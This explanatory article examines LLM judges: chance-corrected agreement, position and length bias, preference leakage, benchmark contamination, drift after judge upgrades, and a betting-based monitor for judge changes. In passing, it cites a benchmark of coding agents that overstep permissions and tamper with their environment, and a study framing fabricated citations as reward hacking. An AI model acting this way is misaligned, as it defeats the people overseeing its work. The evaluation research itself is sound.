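# Judge drift and benchmark leakage in LLM-graded evaluation, and whether better scores mean less real-world harm

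## How one model grades another, and what a score must do to show less harm

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because many questions about a chatbot's output have no answer key. No simple program can tell whether medical advice is sound, and the people who can are slow and expensive. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes automated tests, often with an LLM as the grader, as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. The grades feed rankings, release decisions and claims that a new model is safer than the last one. Safety claims are the hardest of these to support, because a grade records one model's assessment of another's output, not whether anyone was harmed.

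The method took its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions, and found that it agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. They measured helpfulness and largely left safety aside.

### From test prompt to release decision

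A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot gives less dangerous medical advice than the old one might collect, for example, 1,000 questions about medicines, run both chatbots on them and store the answers. A script then pastes each question and answer into a fixed template, the judge prompt, which specifies what the judge model should look for and how it should reply. The criteria in the template are called the rubric. The script extracts a verdict from each of the judge's text replies, and the verdicts add up to a score for each chatbot. The score goes onto a leaderboard (a public ranking of models) or to the managers who decide on the release.

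In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the grading step as E ← P(x ⊕ C). A language model P receives the material x joined to a context C, usually a prompt template, and produces an evaluation E. Changing either the model or the template can therefore change the score of an unchanged answer.

A stable leaderboard is poor evidence that the judge applied its rubric, because combining verdicts into ratings can hide departures from it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The benchmark's software turns the judge's five-point verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times, and fits a statistical model that gives every chatbot one strength rating. The resulting order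 looked almost perfectly stable. But the researchers also had each judge score five separate criteria, such as correctness and safety, and used those scores to predict its overall verdicts. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Both are old models by now, but the same aggregation could hide the problem in newer judges.

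### Three formats, one answer

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take for a headache. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, but that one tablet should be fine.

In single-answer scoring, the judge model grades one answer on its own and might give it 5 out of 10. The score is easy to produce and average, but it doesn't show why the answer lost points. It also depends heavily on what the judge treats as a 5. Zheng and colleagues expected such absolute scores to fluctuate more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

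In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A second answer that tells the user to avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist about an alternative would beat the first. The first would beat a third answer that doesn't mention bleeding, but that win wouldn't make it any safer. Pairwise results rank models but don't show whether any of them is good enough. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 190 for 20 models.

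A rubric checklist splits the judgment into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer names the bleeding risk, sends the user to a doctor or pharmacist, and avoids encouraging the user to take the tablet. The answer does only the first, so it meets one criterion of three, and the developer can see which two it failed. But whoever wrote the list decided what counts, so a dangerous answer can pass if its particular danger isn't on the list.

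### Why 90% agreement can describe a weak judge

To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of answers and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Raw agreement, the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, makes judges look better than they are because some matches would occur by chance, and most would when one verdict is much more common than the other.

Suppose pharmacists label 1,000 of the chatbot's answers as dangerous or acceptable, and a judge labels the same ones.

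| | Judge: dangerous | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists: dangerous | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Pharmacists: acceptable | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The verdicts match on 900 answers, which is 90% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance with the formula κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and pharmacists assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates. Here p_e is 0.06 × 0.08 for "dangerous" plus 0.94 × 0.92 for "acceptable", or about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge missed 60 of the 80 dangerous answers. Labeling every answer acceptable would give higher raw agreement, 92%, but a kappa of 0. The judge labeled 6% of answers dangerous, close to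 the pharmacists' 8%, so anyone who compared only these totals would think the judge was performing well.

Kappa can also mislead when events are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports a kappa of 0.85 between the judge Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators on improper file reads. On tampering with the computing environment, which hardly ever occurred, kappa was −0.01 despite high raw agreement, because there were so few positive cases that a handful of disagreements brought it down. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that neither raw agreement nor kappa can show whether a judge misses violations or reports ones that didn't happen. They ask researchers to publish the whole table of counts, like the one above, or at least the judge's rates of both kinds of error. This seems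 like the least that evaluations of harm should report, since harm is usually rare.

In the largest check of this kind, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers through three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was at least 33.8 percentage points for every judge, including the newest.

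Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally likely, one in three would match by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. This fits the 2023 data, in which GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties and 66% with them. Against the same one-in-three baseline, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49. A judge's headline agreement rate can therefore depend on how researchers handle ties, which Rao and Callison-Burch found, in a survey of 24 papers, that they rarely specify.

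The judges' performance also depended on the benchmark. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the kappas of the same 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did consistently well on both. They ranked fourth and first, respectively, on the third benchmark, RewardBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models might judge better in ordinary use.

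Whether a judge matches human agreement depends on how that agreement is measured. Many studies pool several people's ratings into a median label, score the judge against it, and then compare the result with how well individual raters agree with each other. This favours the judge because a median is less noisy than any one person's ratings. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave humans the same advantage by holding out each rater in turn and scoring them against the median of the others. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies all scored lower overall than the held-out human. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement.

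### Position and length

One systematic error is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it by showing judges two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Their remedy was to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer won both times.

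Consistent verdicts don't rule out position bias, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet the rate at which it chose the first answer differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. Agreement between different judges is no safer a guide. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

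Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by rephrasing a list and pasting the new version in front of the old one. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer better 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. By 2026 the problem looked much smaller. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and winning for all 21 judges, though they used a single prompt template and did not deliberately pad the answers.

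### What a claim of less harm needs

Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers from the developer's old chatbot as dangerous and 3% of answers from the new one. We can conclude that the new model will hurt fewer people only if four things change together.

| Link | In the example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge score | Share of test answers that the judge flags | Run the judge |
| True behaviour on the test | Share of the same answers that pharmacists would call dangerous | Have pharmacists label them |
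| Behaviour in deployment | Share of dangerous answers in real conversations | Sample real conversations |
| Effect on people | Bleeds, wrong doses, hospital visits | Trials or health records |

Each row is a broader claim than the one above it, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes from measurement theory the rule that broader claims need stronger evidence. A typical validation study, which uses kappa to measure agreement with human labels, covers only the step from the first row to the second.

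Judge drift, a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to the intended human standard, breaks that same step. It can come from a new judge model (a version shift), an edited prompt, different test cases or a changed human standard. If the developer graded the old chatbot in spring and the new one in autumn, a change in the judge alone could explain the fall from 6% to 3%. Norman and colleagues present their own figures as a snapshot of five weeks and warn that companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it.

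Preference leakage also makes the judge's score a less accurate measure of how a model behaves on the test. It arises when developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and then use the teacher or a related model as the judge. For example, a company might train a small chatbot on answers from GPT-4o and then have GPT-4o grade it. Researchers have tested this kind of arrangement with students of GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA. The student may score higher because it sounds like its teacher, even on questions that neither model has seen.

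Test-set contamination is a different fault, in which the benchmark's own questions or answers end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers gave it a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It then wrote out the next problems in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. The model reproduced 96% of the set this way. Its score fell from 100 to 3.66 when the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong. The lower score is a minimum, since the model might have solved some of those problems unaided.

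HumanEval needs no judge, because a computer runs the code and checks the result. The model's answers were correct, so its score accurately reflects its performance on the test, but not on problems it has not memorised. An unrelated judge helps against preference leakage and fresh questions help against contamination, but neither remedy helps with the other problem.

Even an accurate gain on a clean benchmark may bring no matching improvement in deployed behaviour or in outcomes for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance does not reliably predict what models do in real use. Part of the reason is that test prompts leave out context. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of hate speech, where whether a sentence is harmful can depend on who is speaking and who is being addressed.

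The last step, from the deployed model's behaviour to its effect on people, depends on things no test of the model measures, such as how many people use it and whether they follow its advice. If the new chatbot halves the rate of dangerous answers but three times as many people ask it about their medicines, the number of dangerous answers rises by half.

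## Three judge upgrades tested on the same frozen proposals

Developers who replace an LLM judge with a newer version usually keep the prompt, the rubric and the passing score, so the new scores look comparable with the old ones. Those who expect a difference often assume that the newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested that assumption in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by having old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could keep exact copies of each version. Only the judge's version changed, apart from random variation in the sampled text.

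The proposals came from SoundnessBench, a benchmark by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built from 1,099 real research proposals. Zhang and Yang used 348 of them, based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Each came with human reviewers' soundness scores and the weaknesses they had found. The researchers set aside 48 as an anchor set, a fixed group with frozen human labels, made up of 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300, called the pool, represented a judge's everyday work. Research proposals, like medical advice, have no answer key, though grading them is not safety testing.

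Two of the upgrades were small revisions at the same size, from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (Alibaba, 27 billion parameters) and from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (Mistral, 24 billion). The third, from Google's Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, moved to a new generation and a slightly larger model. Zhang and Yang preregistered the work in six stages, fixing the prompts, analysis code and tests for each stage before generating any of that stage's judge outputs. Preregistration matters here because a search through 14,882 judge calls could easily turn up a striking difference by chance. They also logged 17 later amendments.

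### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge version v as a function that turns a proposal x into a score:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and b_v is a constant that makes the judge generous or harsh overall. The function g_v converts the total into the reported score. An upgrade can change any of these, and each change causes a different failure.

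The table shows five invented proposals. The old judge's score is three quarters soundness and one quarter novelty. The last three columns each show a possible replacement for that judge.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | New judge: origin moved | New judge: order changed | New judge: resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
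| C | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean | | | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

All three replacements raise the mean from 6 to 7, so a report that gives only the mean can't tell them apart.

When the origin moves, only b_v changes. Every score is one point higher, so recalibrating by subtracting one point recovers the old scores exactly.

When the order of the proposals changes, the judge's weights have changed. The new judge in this column counts novelty three times as much as soundness and adds a point. Subtracting one point restores the mean, but C still beats A. A sixth proposal with 6 for both soundness and novelty would get 6 from the old judge, the same as C, but 7 from the new one, which gives C a 9. No conversion of old scores can turn a 6 into both a 7 and a 9, so the developer has to run the new judge on the old material.

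When the new judge loses resolution, g_v is almost flat, so good and bad proposals get the same number. Subtracting one point from five 7s just gives five 6s. In this case, Zhang and Yang advise against using the new judge at all, at least with that prompt.

### What the upgrades did

The table gives shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores are spread. For Qwen, a third of a standard deviation is about half a point. The separation column shows how far apart the judge placed the sound and the flawed anchors, so a higher number is better.

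| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old → new | Top 30% of pool replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and also better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a change of origin.

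Gemma's shift is much less certain. The 95% interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the result on the anchors was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated worst, but 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated best, and these shifts partly cancel in the average.

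Zhang and Yang treat that reversal as the clearest sign that Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. But a judge that only used more of its scale, marking weak work lower and strong work higher, could produce the same reversal without swapping any two proposals. Kendall's τ is better evidence because it compares how two sets of scores order every pair of items. It equals 1 when they agree on every pair. When the researchers ran each version twice over the pool, τ between the two runs was 0.70 for Gemma 3 and 0.82 for Gemma 4. Between the two versions, it was only 0.51.

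Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, though its assessments of the proposals seemed fine. It wrote a different, specific justification for each one. When the researchers asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. It failed only at turning its assessments into scores. A developer who spot-checked the written justifications would probably have approved this judge.

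The 59% turnover in Mistral's top proposals needs careful interpretation. The top 30% of 300 proposals is 90, but only about 21 had a score different from the common one, so the tie-breaking rule must have picked at least 69 of the 90. Mistral-Small 3.1 was also inconsistent, replacing 38% of its own top group when it scored the pool a second time. In a separate comparison that subtracts this kind of noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the upgrade for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Before that subtraction, the totals are about 38%, 52% and 34%, so Mistral has the lowest turnover in this comparison, although its 59% was the highest in the other. The evidence that Mistral's scores collapsed onto one value is solid, and the turnover figure adds little to that finding.

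The collapse also depended on the wording of the prompt. Paraphrasing the rubric raised the spread from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94 with the original wording. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no difference. On 48 pieces of Python code, half with a planted bug, Mistral-Small 3.2's scores didn't collapse, though they were 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor's. Qwen's scores, which had shifted clearly on proposals, barely moved on code. So a developer can't assume that an upgrade will behave the same way on different tasks.

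Editing the judge prompt can be as disruptive as replacing the model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that ChatGPT graded the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt and gave mean scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. This is an extreme case, because the sample was small and every output failed under the first prompt for breaking the required format. But a dashboard that plotted the three means in sequence would have shown a large improvement even though the outputs had not changed.

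### Why the same facts did not close the gap

The newer judges may score the proposals differently because they have more knowledge from training. Qwen 3.6 could name the paper behind 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and a judge that can identify a paper may also have information about how well it was received. If that knowledge explains the difference, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together.

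Zhang and Yang used Phi-4, a model from another family, to extract neutral facts from each proposal, such as which datasets the experiments would use. Old and new judges then scored the proposal with these facts attached. In a control condition, a matched placebo replaced the facts with a list of true but useless statements, such as that reinforcement learning is a subfield of machine learning. This controlled for any effect of making the prompt longer or more formal.

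| Gap between versions, in standard deviations | Rubric only | With real facts | With placebo facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The useless statements narrowed the gap more than the real facts did. Without this placebo, the researchers might have attributed an effect to the facts' content that seems to come from their format, although the format effect was statistically clear only for Qwen. Across both families, the real facts closed 0.06 standard deviations of the gap, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. Qwen's shift was about as large on proposals from 2026, after the models' training data ended, which is another reason that memory of published papers is an unlikely explanation.

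The researchers also tried a stronger intervention, giving the judge a short list of the proposal's defects drawn from the reviewers' criticisms. This narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma. In a preregistered repeat on Mistral it had no detectable effect, but with only 33 proposals the interval was wide enough to include a useful effect. More encouragingly for newer judges, when the list came from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 took 0.95 points off sound proposals and Qwen 3.6 only 0.30.

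These experiments do not rule out missing information as an explanation for the gap, because neither judge received most of what a human reviewer would have used. By a rough word-matching measure, the neutral facts covered about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had identified, and the defect lists covered 29%. Nobody has yet tried facts written by experts.

To recalibrate the scores, Zhang and Yang fitted a linear conversion from old scores to new ones on 24 anchors and applied it to other proposals. For Qwen, this turned a small shift towards leniency into a slightly larger one towards strictness. For Gemma, it made a nearly negligible difference more than ten times as large, partly because Gemma 3 had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fit a line. With 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the pool, the conversion typically removed about three quarters or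 more of Qwen's average shift, but for Gemma it still usually failed with 80.

In both families, even a conversion fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between proposals in the gap between judge versions. Much of Qwen's variation is probably noise, since the gaps from two rounds of scoring had a correlation of just 0.25. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so the proposals' scores really had shifted by different amounts, as in the order column of the invented example.

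### An audit before the switch

Since the three failures need different responses, Zhang and Yang propose that developers run a small audit before a new judge scores anything that matters. Both versions score the anchor set several times, and the developer then makes three checks in order:

1. If the new judge puts more than half the anchors on a single score, or separates sound from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations, don't deploy it.
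2. If the two versions agree with each other on the order of the anchors less than either agrees with itself on a second run, rescore the old material or keep the old judge.
3. If the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, recalibrate.

The researchers estimate that an audit takes about 200 judge calls. Their audits of hosted models used 288, because each of two judges scored 48 anchors three times. When the judge was healthy, about 24 anchors were enough if the set was chosen to include both sound and flawed items.

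Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the fairest test is on judges they had not used to make that choice. One such pair was GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the newer model was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, still separated sound from flawed proposals well, and disagreed with the older one on 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. Zhang and Yang concluded that recalibration was needed. When they then scored 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and disagreement reached 33%, which recalibration reduced to 19%. The anchors had therefore revealed the problem but underestimated its size, whereas for Gemma they had overestimated the shift.

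The second check doesn't fit this verdict. On the anchors, τ between the two GPT versions was 0.85, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version reached against itself. A developer following the procedure literally would have stopped there and rescored. The same is true for Qwen, the study's main example of a change that recalibration can repair. The two versions agreed less with each other than with themselves in all four upgrades for which the researchers measured this, so the developer would never have reached the third check. When Zhang and Yang evaluated the audit on the GPT pair, they applied only the thresholds for resolution and for pass-or-fail disagreement. The order check needs some allowance for small changes before anyone can use it.

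An audit done when the judge is switched also can't detect changes that a provider later makes to a hosted judge. Detecting those requires continuous monitoring with anchors. The audit's results also apply only to the kind of material in the anchor set, as Mistral's very different behaviour on code shows.

### Is a newer judge stricter, or more accurate?

Upgrades don't always make judges stricter. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, GPT became stricter, and Gemma's direction is unclear. In a fifth comparison, DeepSeek's stronger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its lighter "flash" model, but these are two tiers of one product, not successive versions. The three preregistered upgrades are enough to refute a universal rule, but they aren't a representative sample, and Zhang and Yang don't claim that leniency is typical.

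*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), another preregistered study, also found shifts in severity when it tested five version changes in essay graders. Severity shifted in all five, and the direction varied even within one company's models. The researchers had predicted that upgrades would change severity, but they had wrongly expected agreement with human graders to stay the same. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. It also rose clearly for Amazon's Nova, fell slightly for Claude Opus and showed no clear change for Llama.

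Some upgrades do make a judge much more accurate. Of the six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. The upgrade from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 also changed the order of proposals more than the Qwen upgrade did. A change of order can therefore be an improvement, and a developer who kept Gemma 3 so that scores stayed comparable would have kept a worse judge. It is better to store old outputs and grade them again with the new judge. If the developer from the earlier example has the spring chatbot's answers on file, running the autumn judge over both sets will show whether the fall from 6% to 3% dangerous answers still appears, though not whether the autumn judge is right about what is dangerous.

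In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) looked for accuracy gains along two upgrade paths: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. They compared each model with the one before it on three sets of pairwise comparisons with known human preferences, making 18 tests in all. Only two gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between those two models.

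No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. LLMBar has only 419 pairs and could miss a small gain, so the releases may not be equally good. The MiniMax judges were less affected by answer order than the smallest Qwen3, which changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the researchers swapped the answers. But M2.7 still changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases, slightly more than the lowest rate among the MiniMax releases.

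*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct test of judgment about safety, though a specialized one. It measures whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced safety researchers do. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance despite leading results on general tests of AI agents.

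Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but models did anyway, which explains part of the failure. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points on average.

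Recent models were not necessarily good judges. Baig and colleagues tested models released between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and all except Fable 5 scored within the range that chance could produce. Each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably, and a score somewhat below 50% may just be bad luck. The benchmark could still have detected a model that judged as well as the researchers, but no model judged that well.

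The human standard is itself unreliable. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's accuracy did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

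## A monitor that separates a changed judge from a worse product

An audit before a judge upgrade helps only if the developer knows the upgrade is coming. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes measuring output quality, often with an LLM judge, as the most common way to monitor a deployed LLM application for drift. Suppose the developer's medicine chatbot is now answering real users, and its average quality score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The chatbot may be giving worse answers, or the judge may have changed.

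Providers sometimes swap the model behind an unchanged name. Google announced on 8 October 2026 that it now routes requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and in March it pointed gemini-3-pro-preview to version 3.1. The release notes listed both changes. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Google redirected a Gemini 2.5 model with a specific date in its name to a later one without notice.

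In June 2026, Yitao Li proposed a monitor that distinguishes a change in the judge from a decline in the product, and tested it in simulations built from real judge scores.

### Two judges and a frozen set of answers

A cheap judge scores every live answer. Li used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which costs about an eighth as much per answer as the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cheap judge scores some qualities poorly. On verbosity, for example, its scores correlated at only 0.23 with the strong judge's.

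The strong judge therefore scores a sample of the live answers, 30% in Li's main setup, and the monitor uses that sample to correct the cheap judge's scores, a technique called prediction-powered inference. For example, if the cheap judge's helpfulness scores average 0.13 higher than the strong judge's, the monitor adjusts for the difference. The main alarm sounds when the corrected quality falls below its earlier level. Li tracks each combination of topic and criterion separately, because a fall confined to one topic can disappear in an average over all of them. In a test with a severe fall and a 20% sample, averaging over topics missed the fall in 68% of runs, compared with 12% for separate tracking.

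After every five live answers, the strong judge also rescores one anchor drawn at random from a set of 200. The anchor answers and their human ratings stay the same, and the chatbot's new answers never enter the set, so only a change in the judge can shift the average anchor score. "Judge" here means everything that produces the score, including the prompt, the settings and any tools.

In one study, rescoring old items showed that the LLM judge had changed partway through. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had a judge with web access classify 31,980 citations written by other models as real, fabricated or unverifiable. Midway through, the share it called fabricated jumped from 37% to 49%, although the mix of questions and models had hardly changed. Naboulsi later reran the judge on 500 of the same citations with identical prompts. Among the 250 from the first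 part of the run, the number it called fabricated rose from 83 to 111, mostly because it switched citations from unverifiable to fabricated.

The cause of that change is still unknown. The judge's reported search effort had dropped when its verdicts first shifted, but the verdicts did not shift back when the effort later recovered. A developer who monitored only search effort would have concluded that the problem was over.

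### A bet against the unchanged judge

Scores on individual anchors vary, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when a run of unusual scores is too long to be chance. The rule also has to allow for checking after every anchor. A single significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In live monitoring, successive tests usually share much of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they still accumulate.

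Li instead uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's wealth. The null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that the judge has not changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis at each anchor check, at odds that would be fair if it were true. The gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1 if the judge has not changed, but well-chosen bets make the wealth grow if it has. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) treats the accumulated winnings as the measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the game as an interpretation that nobody needs to play.

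Because of Ville's inequality, the developer can check the wealth at every step and choose when to stop without weakening the test. As *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game continues. If the gambler could reach 200 in more than one game in 200, stopping at that point would leave an average of more than 1 unit per game, which fair bets don't allow.

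For each anchor, the monitor subtracts the human rating from the judge's score and rescales this gap to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.5 means the two agree. The average gap over all the anchors before monitoring starts is the baseline, q₀. If g is the gap at the latest check and λ is the size of the bet, the two updates are:

- **Gap above baseline:** new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(g − q₀)]
- **Gap below baseline:** new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(q₀ − g)]

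The monitor sets λ using only earlier gaps, because a bet chosen after seeing the result could always win. It also caps λ so that wealth can't become negative.

The direction labels are easy to reverse. A gap above the baseline means the judge has become more lenient, because it now gives the same answers higher scores, and a gap below means it has become stricter. With a baseline of 0.50 and a gap of 0.40, a bet of size 1 multiplies the "below" wealth by 1.10 and the "above" wealth by 0.90.

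The monitor runs both bets for each of R criteria and sounds the anchor alarm when any bet reaches 2R/α. Splitting the false-alarm allowance α equally across the 2R bets keeps the total chance of a false anchor alarm at or below α. With five criteria and an α of 5%, the threshold is 10/0.05, or 200. Li used an α of 10% in the experiments, which halves the threshold to 100.

Suppose the baseline is 0.50, every gap after the change is 0.55, and the bet size is 1. Each check then multiplies the "above" wealth by 1.05:

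| Anchor checks since the change | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 131.5 |
| 109 | 204.0 |

The wealth passes 200 at check 109, because ln 200 / ln 1.05 is about 108.6. At one anchor for every five live answers, that takes about 545 live answers. Real gaps vary, which slows the wealth's growth. Gaps that alternated between 0.65 and 0.45 would still average 0.55, but the alarm would take about 120 checks.

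E-processes allow results to be checked at any time, but *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) states that they often lose substantial power, the ability to detect a real effect, when the maximum sample size is fixed. An experiment with a planned end could often do better with another method, but live monitoring usually has no planned end.

### A race between two alarms

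A stricter judge lowers the live scores as well as the anchor scores, so it can set off the main alarm even when the chatbot hasn't changed. Li's rule therefore adds a guard window of W more live answers after the main alarm. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the verdict is that the judge changed; otherwise, it is that the product changed. The verdict is also a changed judge if only the anchor alarm sounds.

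When the judge has changed, the monitor blames the product only if

main alarm time + W < anchor alarm time.

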